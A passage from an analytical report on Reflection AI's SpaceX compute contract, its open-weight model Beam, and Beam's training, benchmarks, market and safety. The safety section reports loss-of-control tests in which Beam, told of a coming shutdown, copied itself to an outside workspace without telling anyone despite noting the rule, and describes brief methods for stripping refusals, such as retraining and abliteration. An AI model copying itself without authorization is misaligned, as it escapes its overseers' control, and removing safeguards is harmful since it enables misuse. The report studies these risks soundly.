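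The direct losses to its suppliers would also be modest. SpaceX would lose about 3% of its revenue but could rent the machines out again. Nvidia would lose its $800 million and a useful partner. Nebius might lose more relative to its size, since it is smaller than either and Reflection owes it more than $1 billion over their contract.

However, Reflection is unlikely to fail in isolation. The most probable cause would be a general loss of confidence in AI, which would affect the other tenants at the same time. SpaceX could then lose several customers within a few months, when few others wanted the machines, while still owing interest on the $25 billion of bonds it sold in June. It would presumably buy fewer chips, so Nvidia would lose sales just as its shares in Reflection and Nebius were falling in value. Reflection's rent is too small to start such a chain of losses, but the same pattern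 across much larger contracts is a good reason to take the Bank's warning seriously.

### What if Nvidia buys Reflection?

Nvidia's October talks with Reflection could solve Reflection's money problem and make the financing more circular. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, lists the possible outcomes as a purchase, a larger stake, a supply of chips, or an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company.

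If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, Reflection's ability to pay SpaceX would no longer be in doubt. Nvidia agreed in September to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so it could easily afford the contract's $1.8 billion a year. But Nvidia would then be paying SpaceX, one of its own customers, to use chips it had sold to SpaceX. If Nvidia instead gave Reflection computing power in return for shares, Reflection would need less cash, and outside investors would have less say in whether the computing was worth its cost.

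An acqui-hire could be worse for SpaceX. Reflection would still hold the contract but would have few researchers left to use the machines, and it could end the contract with 90 days' notice. Nvidia might choose an acqui-hire anyway because it would probably avoid a long antitrust review. Nvidia reached a similar deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, with the chip startup Groq in December 2025. The Justice Department is now investigating whether Nvidia designed that deal to escape antitrust review, according to a New York Times report that Constantin cited. A second such deal might therefore not go through as easily.

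## What has Reflection built since the deal?

Reflection announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October, less than four months after the SpaceX deal. The model's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell it. Beam is efficient for its size, but it ranked only tenth among open-weight models on the best-known independent index. Training it took surprisingly little computing. The two main training runs together would have taken about 26 days on 18,000 GPUs, the best estimate of how many Reflection rents from SpaceX.

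### Beam's design

Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, through a common design called a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and a router chooses eight of them to process each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using every parameter for each token.

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model designs, lists 52 layers for Beam, 49 of them with experts. In 43 layers, a token can draw only on the 512 tokens around and before it. The other nine cover the whole text, which can be about a million tokens long. Beam works only with text, while several rivals also accept images.

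Along with Beam's weights, Reflection released code templates for adapting the model, tools for checking how an adaptation changes its abilities and safeguards, and ready-made settings for popular hosting software, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). It also released smaller versions of Beam, which store each parameter less precisely and lose some quality, and a small "drafter" model that speeds up answers by guessing the next few tokens for Beam to check.

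Reflection kept its full pre-training data and training pipeline private, Turing Post noted, as the company had said it would in 2025.

### How Reflection trained it

According to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026), Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks, using 6,144 GB300s. It then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 GB300s, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection believes this was one of the largest reinforcement learning runs by any open lab.

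To practice computer tasks, a model needs sandboxes, isolated environments where it can run programs without damaging anything outside. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for experiments and tests. They ran on ordinary processors at Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, using up to 883,006 virtual processors at once. SpaceX therefore did not supply all of Beam's computing, and Reflection had to pay for these processors on top of its rent.

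During reinforcement learning, Reflection penalized Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a crude penalty teaches a model to give up, because giving up takes fewer tokens than doing the work. His solution was to train for much longer, until the model learned to be brief and still succeed. He also said that Beam lost nothing by being brief, which is hard to judge without a version trained the same way but with no penalty.

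Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026) reported that Reflection says it did not use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This matters to customers who want to avoid Chinese technology. Reflection's closest American rival, Thinking Machines Lab, used data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Other AI models may have influenced Beam too. Constantin reported that Beam learned to ask them questions when it had web access. If it did so in attempts that earned a reward, their answers affected its training, though probably only slightly.

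### Did Reflection train Beam at Colossus 2?

Reflection probably did at least the larger run at Colossus 2. Riley reported that the company trained Beam on the GB300s there, and the dates allow it. Axios wrote in June that Reflection had immediate access to the machines, and Beam's announcement came 15 weeks later, which left enough time for two four-week runs.

Reflection also had no other obvious source for 10,500 GB300s. It pays Nebius, its only other known supplier of the chips, about $24 million a month. For that sum to cover 10,500 GPUs, Nebius would have had to charge about $3.10 per GPU-hour, little more than it costs to own them.

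It is less certain where Reflection pre-trained Beam. Nebius could have supplied 6,144 GPUs at about $5.35 per GPU-hour, almost exactly what Anthropic pays SpaceX. Reflection had also secured a cluster by October 2025 and was already training models when it signed with SpaceX, so it could have begun pre-training Beam before it moved into Colossus 2.

### How much computing did Beam need?

The usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token gives an estimate for pre-training:

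6 × 23.4 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Beam's training compute is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. It is almost the same as that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, which used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens by Huxiu's figures. That also comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam was trained on more text but used less computation per token.

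The rule can't give a figure for the reinforcement learning because Reflection has not said how many tokens the 100 million attempts contained. But even if all 10,500 GPUs had run at 40% of their rated speed for four weeks, they would have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Beam's total would still be less than a third of 10²⁶.

GPU-hours are a better measure of how much of the rented capacity Beam occupied. The last column is based on the assumption that both runs took place at Colossus 2.

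| Stage | GPUs | GPU-hours | Share of an 18,000-GPU cluster during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, just under four weeks | 6,144 | up to 4.1 million | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning, four weeks | 10,500 | 7.1 million | 58% |
| Both | | up to 11.2 million | |

The two runs would cost about $129 million at Google's price of $11.50 per GPU-hour, or $59 million at Anthropic's price of $5.30, both less than one month of Reflection's rent. A cluster of 18,000 GPUs provides almost 40 million GPU-hours in three months, so Beam's final runs needed at most 28% of the computing Reflection paid for between July and September, or about 13% if the cluster has 39,000 GPUs.

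Reflection may have used the rest for experiments, failed runs or a larger model, or may have left some of it idle. Experiments alone could account for much of it.

The figures also suggest that the GPUs ran far below their rated speed. In four weeks, 6,144 GB300s could at most perform 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Beam's pre-training required 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 9% of that, whereas a large, well-run cluster might achieve 40%. Mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently, because GPUs must constantly send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. The simple rule also leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Breakdowns do not seem to be the reason, since Reflection told Deutscher's publication that its cluster had practically no downtime.

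A larger model might use the hardware better. But if Reflection's next model also ran at 9% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 18,000 GPUs for more than nine months, compared with two months at 40%.

### How good is Beam?

Reflection itself placed Beam behind the best Chinese models. It said that Beam was competitive with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, on coding and on tasks that require many steps, and was approaching Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. It put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ahead of Beam. As Forlini pointed out, Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 in August, so that comparison was slightly out of date.

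The table combines scores from Reflection with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. FutureSearch reported both the October index scores and the later ones.

| Test | What it measures | Tester | Beam | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks on a computer by typing commands | Reflection | 80.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in existing software | Reflection | 80.9 | Inkling: 77.6 |
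| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, October 2026 | An average over many kinds of test | Artificial Analysis | 30 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 46 |
| The same index after its version 5 update | An average over newer tests | Artificial Analysis | 17.7 | Inkling 2 Small: about 30.6; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46.5 |

Beam looks much better on Reflection's tests than on the independent index, partly because the company trained it mainly for coding and agent work, while the index is broader. In version 5, coding counts for a quarter of the score, and knowledge work, science and general ability make up the rest, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Some of the new tests also include images for models that can read them, which may put a text-only model at a disadvantage. Developers can also choose favorable settings when they test their own models, although there is no sign that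 Reflection did anything unusual.

Beam's score fell from 30 to 17.7 after Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests in version 5 of its index, which replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. The drop does not mean that the model got worse. Beam's distance from the leader is more informative. It grew from 16 points to almost 29, partly because the tests are harder and partly because a stronger leading model was released.

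The best closed models are even further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks versions of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra highest in intelligence. Beam does better on speed, coming just behind the low-effort settings of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, in time per task.

### What does the efficiency claim leave out?

Reflection promotes Beam mainly by claiming that it matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less inference compute. Press reports describe the comparison differently. Constantin names GLM-5.2, Huxiu names GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Luna, and Forlini refers to open models from Western companies. The claim may be true of several of these, but a buyer would need to know which model Reflection compared with Beam on each test.

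A model that uses fewer tokens can be cheaper even if each token costs more. In Marshall's example, one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 to fix a bug, for a total of three cents. A second model costs twice as much per token but uses only 10,000 for the same fix, for a total of two cents.

Reflection's claim has some independent support. On the day of the announcement, Artificial Analysis wrote that early results suggested Beam would be one of the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reproduced. Beam's short time per task is also consistent with the claim, although that time depends partly on the speed of the host's machines. A model can also finish quickly because it gives up, so cost per solved task would be a better measure than cost per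 attempt.

But Reflection estimated the compute from active parameters and called the result approximate, not a measured cost. This leaves out several things that users pay for:

- All 501 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though Beam uses fewer than 5% of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 500 gigabytes.
- Reflection's chart counts the tokens that a model writes. A coding agent also reads files, instructions and error messages, and often reads far more than it writes.
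- Hosts set their own prices. Reflection's service was free during its test period, so there was no price to compare with the $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens that hosts charged for Meta's new open model.

The chart also omits DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory best known for efficient models. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. If so, that comparison would have been more persuasive than most of those Reflection published.

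### The competition in open-weight models

Chinese developers led in open-weight models well before Beam's release. In April 2026 the three best open-weight models on the index were all Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. The leading closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). These scores come from an older version of the index and are not comparable with Beam's. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

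The lead also shows in how much developers use the models. On the day Reflection announced Beam, Forlini checked the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The highest-ranked American open model was Nvidia's Nemotron, in sixth place, and the next was OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 19th.

The table gives Raschka's figures for some of the large models released within five weeks of Beam.

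| Model | Country | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to Ling 3.0 Flash | China | 13 October | 560 billion | 25 billion | MIT |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | United States | 15 October | 816 billion | 42 billion | Meta's own |
| Beam | United States | 16 October | 501 billion | 23 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Successor to MiniMax M3 | China | 19 October | 428 billion | 23 billion | MiniMax's own |
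| Mistral's largest new model | France | 29 October | 1 trillion | 52 billion | Mistral's own |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| Marin's base model | United States | 17 November | 535 billion | 23 billion | OpenMDW 1.1 |

Beam is one of several recent models of about the same size. Chinese developers released two others within three days of Beam's weights coming out, and Marin, a project that develops models in public, released another a month later.

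Beam benefits more from its license and origin. Capelouto and Gold described it as an option for Western companies and governments that do not want to use Chinese models or are not allowed to. Meta is the more obvious competitor for those buyers. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, but it requires products built on the model to display its name. Companies with more than $20 million in revenue also need a separate agreement to sell access to it. Reflection imposes neither condition. Marshall also estimates that each token from Meta's model takes about 1.8 times as much computing as one from Beam, although Meta has not published how many tokens its model needs per task.

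Reflection's position among Western developers weakened quickly. Beam had beaten Thinking Machines' original Inkling on SWE-bench Verified, but Inkling 2 Small scored almost 13 points higher than Beam on the updated index. There is still little public evidence of how many people use Beam, and Reflection has not followed it with a larger model.

### Has the SpaceX contract paid off?

The best argument in Reflection's favor is how quickly it released Beam. In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's first major model was late January 2027, because the machines at Colossus 2 had come online only in June and FutureSearch thought no one could fit both pre-training and post-training into three months. Reflection released Beam more than three months before the forecast date.

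If Reflection had relied on an estimated 2,900 to 6,300 GPUs from Nebius instead of using SpaceX, the reinforcement learning run would have taken roughly seven to 14 weeks instead of four. That delay would have hurt Reflection in a market where Z.ai replaced its model within about two months, but Reflection could still have built Beam.

Beam is good evidence that Reflection can run a large training project on rented machines, but weak evidence that the machines are worth $150 million a month. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, enough to pay the SpaceX rent for 12 days. Training a model of Beam's size also did not require a cluster this large for three and a half years.

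Reflection's next model should be a better test. The company plans a larger version for early 2027, according to reporting by The Information that FutureSearch cites. Even at the low efficiency of Beam's pre-training run, 18,000 GPUs could do nearly ten times that run's computation in three months. FutureSearch still gives Reflection only an 8% chance of having the top open-weight model at any time before 2028, down from 11% in its earlier forecast. This is partly because Nvidia may buy Reflection first, and Reflection might then stop releasing models under its own name.

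## Does the deal make open-weight AI more independent, and is that safe?

People who download Beam become more independent, because neither Reflection nor SpaceX can take their copies back. Reflection gains less independence, since it trains its models on machines that a competitor can reclaim. The main safety problem is that nobody can take a released model back from people who misuse it, either. Beam probably adds little danger today, because comparable Chinese models are already free. That argument would be much weaker for the leading model Reflection hopes to build.

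### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days before news of the SpaceX deal, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which are rules on supplying sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Axios reported that the administration had threatened to block access for foreign nationals. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days, customers who had built products on those models had to use something else.

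Reflection used the timing to promote open models. Its spokesperson told Axios that "recent events" had shown countries and companies the risks of relying only on closed models. Laskin made the argument more strongly in October, according to Constantin: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open."

The June episode strongly supports Reflection's sales pitch. A third party stopped a service that Anthropic wanted to provide and these customers wanted to pay for.

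### What do downloaded weights protect against?

A bank running Beam on its own servers could have kept using it through a similar order. Reflection cannot raise the price of that copy, change its behavior or read the bank's data. The Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable, so Reflection cannot withdraw the bank's permission to use it. A customer that rents servers can move the model from one host to another.

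But the bank still needs hardware. Beam's 500 gigabytes of weights nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H100s. A foreign government that adopts Beam to escape US export controls would probably run it on Nvidia chips, which are subject to the same kind of controls. It could keep using chips it already had, but it might not be able to buy more.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Users can adapt Beam but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and its license does not guarantee a successor. Reflection, or a buyer such as Nvidia, could keep the next model closed. A government could also block its release before anyone downloaded the weights.

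Chinese open-weight models offer the same protection, so Beam adds most for organizations that cannot use them.

### Reflection's dependence on SpaceX

Reflection has much less control over its own supply, because SpaceX trains Grok at the same site and can end the contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors in one passage of its prospectus that it had enough capacity for both Grok and customers, but Cape Fear Advisors found a risk warning that SpaceX needs significantly more AI chips than it can currently get. Both statements may be true if the first concerns existing commitments and the second concerns future plans. Even then, expecting a shortage would give SpaceX a good reason to keep the right to end the contract.

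Musk's warning in May that SpaceX might need its capacity back was about Anthropic, and neither he nor SpaceX is known to have said the same about Reflection. The reported terms give SpaceX no say over what Reflection trains or whether it releases the weights. But SpaceX could still end the contract if it objected to those decisions, because the reported exit clause does not require it to give a reason.

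SpaceX seems unlikely to end Reflection's contract just to suppress a competitor. Anthropic and Google compete with Grok far more strongly than Reflection does, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to both. It would more plausibly end the contract because it needed the GPUs for Grok or found a customer willing to pay more.

The contract has probably made open-weight AI as a whole somewhat more independent, since it helped a Western developer release a model sooner. It has also put one more developer's computing in buildings that SpaceX controls.

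### What if Reflection lost its machines during a training run?

Reflection could have finished both of Beam's main training runs within the 90-day notice period, even if SpaceX had given notice on the first day of pre-training. Pre-training lasted 21.9 days and the large reinforcement learning run about four weeks, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The notice period offers less protection for a larger model that takes several months to train, and none against a sudden stop, such as a power failure or a court order against the turbines.

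Reflection already has experience with many interruptions. It had to restart Beam's pre-training 103 times, and several power failures disabled its entire fleet of GPUs. (This is hard to reconcile with the practically uninterrupted training that it described to Deutscher.) Each restart begins from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and of the training software's progress. Reflection saved one every 250 training steps, or every 10 to 15 minutes. It typically lost about an hour per restart, mostly because the GPUs took a while to return to full speed.

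If a site closed without warning, Reflection would lose only minutes of training, provided it could still reach the latest checkpoint. If the only copies were stored at the closed site, it could lose the whole run. Reflection could easily guard against this by regularly copying checkpoints elsewhere, since a 7.7-terabyte pre-training checkpoint takes less than two hours to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

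Much of the rest is already outside Memphis. Reflection keeps its prepared training data in Google's cloud storage and runs its sandboxes on Google's and Amazon's clouds. It has also moved experiments between clusters with different generations of hardware, comparing results after each move to check that the new machines are not corrupting the calculations.

Finding replacement GPUs would be harder. Reflection's software relies on very fast links within each rack, so it would need another supplier with similar racks. Its contract with Nebius covers the right chips, but probably only 2,900 to 6,300 of them. That would be enough to repeat Beam's pre-training in about three to seven weeks, but a run designed for 18,000 GPUs would take roughly three to six times as long as planned. Reinforcement learning is easier to run on fewer GPUs, and Reflection changed the size of its training system during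 Beam's run without losing progress.

None of this would affect Beam itself. Its weights are on Hugging Face and on the computers of people who have downloaded them, and those people can run the model without a connection to Memphis. They would miss out only on future models that Reflection could no longer train.

### What are the dangers of releasing weights?

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. Reflection can do this only on its own service. In a job notice titled *Member of Technical Staff*, Reflection describes filters that other hosts could install to catch harmful requests, but it cannot require them to, and a criminal who runs Beam privately will leave the filters out.

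Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Beam refuses some requests because its last stages of training rewarded refusal. Further training on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers can reverse that, usually with a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training. Another method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Reflection's notice lists resistance to both methods as a research problem for the new employee. The measuring tools released with Beam help developers notice accidental damage to the safeguards, but they do not prevent deliberate removal.

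On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The center said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise began before Reflection released Beam's weights, so Beam cannot have started it. The use of resold access also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent all misuse.

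Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Claude resisted automated attacks much better than the open models when the attacker could adapt. The open models sometimes refused in their visible answers but wrote the forbidden content in their reasoning. Tests that grade only the final answer would miss this. Ubicloud did not test Beam, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

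### Why release them anyway?

Reflection argues that open weights make AI safer because outside researchers can inspect a model, attack it and find weaknesses without the developer's permission. They can also study its internal calculations, which they cannot do through an ordinary paid service. Open weights also help defenders, such as a hospital or power company, which can use a model to search their own software for flaws without sending the code to another company.

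Reflection does not apply this argument to everything it makes. In November it launched Laser, a tool whose AI agents break into a customer's systems to find weaknesses, but offers it only to security teams it has vetted, according to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*. The restriction is sensible, and it suggests that the company sees some value in controlling who gets a dangerous capability.

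The best argument for releasing Beam in particular is that it adds little risk, because attackers could already download Kimi K3, which is better at most relevant tasks. Reflection uses this idea, called marginal risk, as its official standard. Under its Open Safety Framework, it rates a danger as "Limited" if a model does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

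Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it doesn't limit total risk well. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release can add little risk while the available models become steadily more dangerous. The argument also applies only to developers that trail the leading open-weight models. Reflection is spending $150 million a month to catch up with those models, and if it overtakes them, it can no longer justify a release by citing a stronger model that is already freely available.

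### How safe is Beam?

Reflection rated Beam as Limited in all four categories of its framework: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The table shows some results from its technical report.

| Test | What it measures | Beam's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | First of 13 open models; 31% is above the median expert |
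| ABC-Bench Screening Evasion | Disguising dangerous DNA sequences from safety checks | 27.9% | 11th of 13; the best scored 46.2% |
| BioTIER | Refusing high-risk biology requests | 64.6% | Second of 13; the best scored 77.1% |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 62.4% | Other models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2% |
| Iris Safety Evaluations | Refusing or redirecting harmful requests of many kinds | 88.9% | Beam also answered 81.5% of harmless requests |

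Beam refused dangerous biology requests more often than most open models, but still failed to refuse about a third of them. Its knowledge is a greater concern than its refusal rate, because the knowledge remains after someone removes the safeguards. Reflection says its future filtering of training data will target individual harms, which implies that Beam's filtering was less specific, though Reflection did try to exclude hacking material such as malware.

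Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too small for such a firm conclusion and had no group working without AI. Beam's refusals may also have lowered its users' scores, so a version without safeguards could do better.

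Reflection tested how well Beam could carry out cyberattacks, using 50 hacking exercises from the security company Irregular. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert-level exercise. It did better than every other Western open model in the comparison and worse than the leading Chinese ones. Reflection acknowledged that better software around the model could raise its score considerably.

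The most worrying result comes from the loss-of-control tests, in which another AI model put Beam in simulated jobs and gave it chances to escape human control. In one scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone. It usually noted beforehand that this was against the rules. Beam never resisted a shutdown in the scenarios designed to test that, and it never weakened oversight of its own work.

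That scenario was one of three that tested for unauthorized persistence, and it accounted for every violation in the group, which had an overall violation rate of 0.3. If the three had similar numbers of valid tests, Beam broke the rules in about nine out of ten attempts in that scenario. Reflection points out that Beam seemed to be aiming to finish the task rather than preserve itself, and that some other models scored zero only because they failed to detect the coming shutdown. Both points are fair, but an unauthorized copy would be a problem whatever the reason for it.

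Outside companies also tested Beam. Gray Swan examined its resistance to attacks, including instructions hidden in material it reads, and Irregular ran its own cyber evaluation. Reflection says the outside tests supported its ratings where they applied. In an ongoing study with Andon Labs, Beam runs a vending business in Reflection's New York office, with spending limits and human approval for bank transfers. These tests are useful, but Reflection arranged them and published the results itself.

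An important test for an open-weight model measures what it can do after a hostile user has retrained it. Before releasing its own open models, OpenAI trained a version for harmful biology and hacking tasks and tested that too, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* has no section on such a test. Most of its results describe Beam as Reflection released it, but a determined attacker would retrain it first.

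### Which laws apply to Reflection?

The main laws on advanced AI cover developers based on computing and revenue. Both American laws in the table use the same computing threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover Reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Probably not |
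| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Probably not |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | Yes, with lighter duties for open models |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably not yet |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all covered developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports. Reflection's published framework and tests appear to be largely voluntary under American law, because Beam's total training compute was less than a third of 10²⁶ FLOP even on generous assumptions, and FutureSearch expects Reflection's annualized revenue to be only about $60 million at the end of 2027.

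If Nvidia bought Reflection, Reflection would pass SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold as soon as Nvidia's sales counted, because the law includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Reflection would still need to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before the law applied.

Beam is much closer to the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving 6.7 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning also counts, and each token takes roughly 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, based on two operations per active parameter to generate it and the usual six to learn from it. Over 100 million attempts, the remaining compute would allow an average of about 360,000 tokens per attempt. Some long tasks may have needed that many, but the average is implausibly high for a model trained to be brief. Beam is therefore probably below the threshold, although smaller training stages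 also count and Reflection has not published a total.

Below that threshold, the EU excuses open-source models from some paperwork but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above it, the exemption ends, and the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The last requirement fits poorly with a model that anyone can download. Reflection's planned larger model could easily exceed the threshold.

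None of these rules gives SpaceX duties as the company that supplies Reflection's computing. SpaceX may have duties as the developer of Grok, but it does not have to check what its customers train or how they test it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers rented. A shutdown would have helped only before a release, because turning off Colossus 2 would not delete copies of Beam that people had already downloaded.
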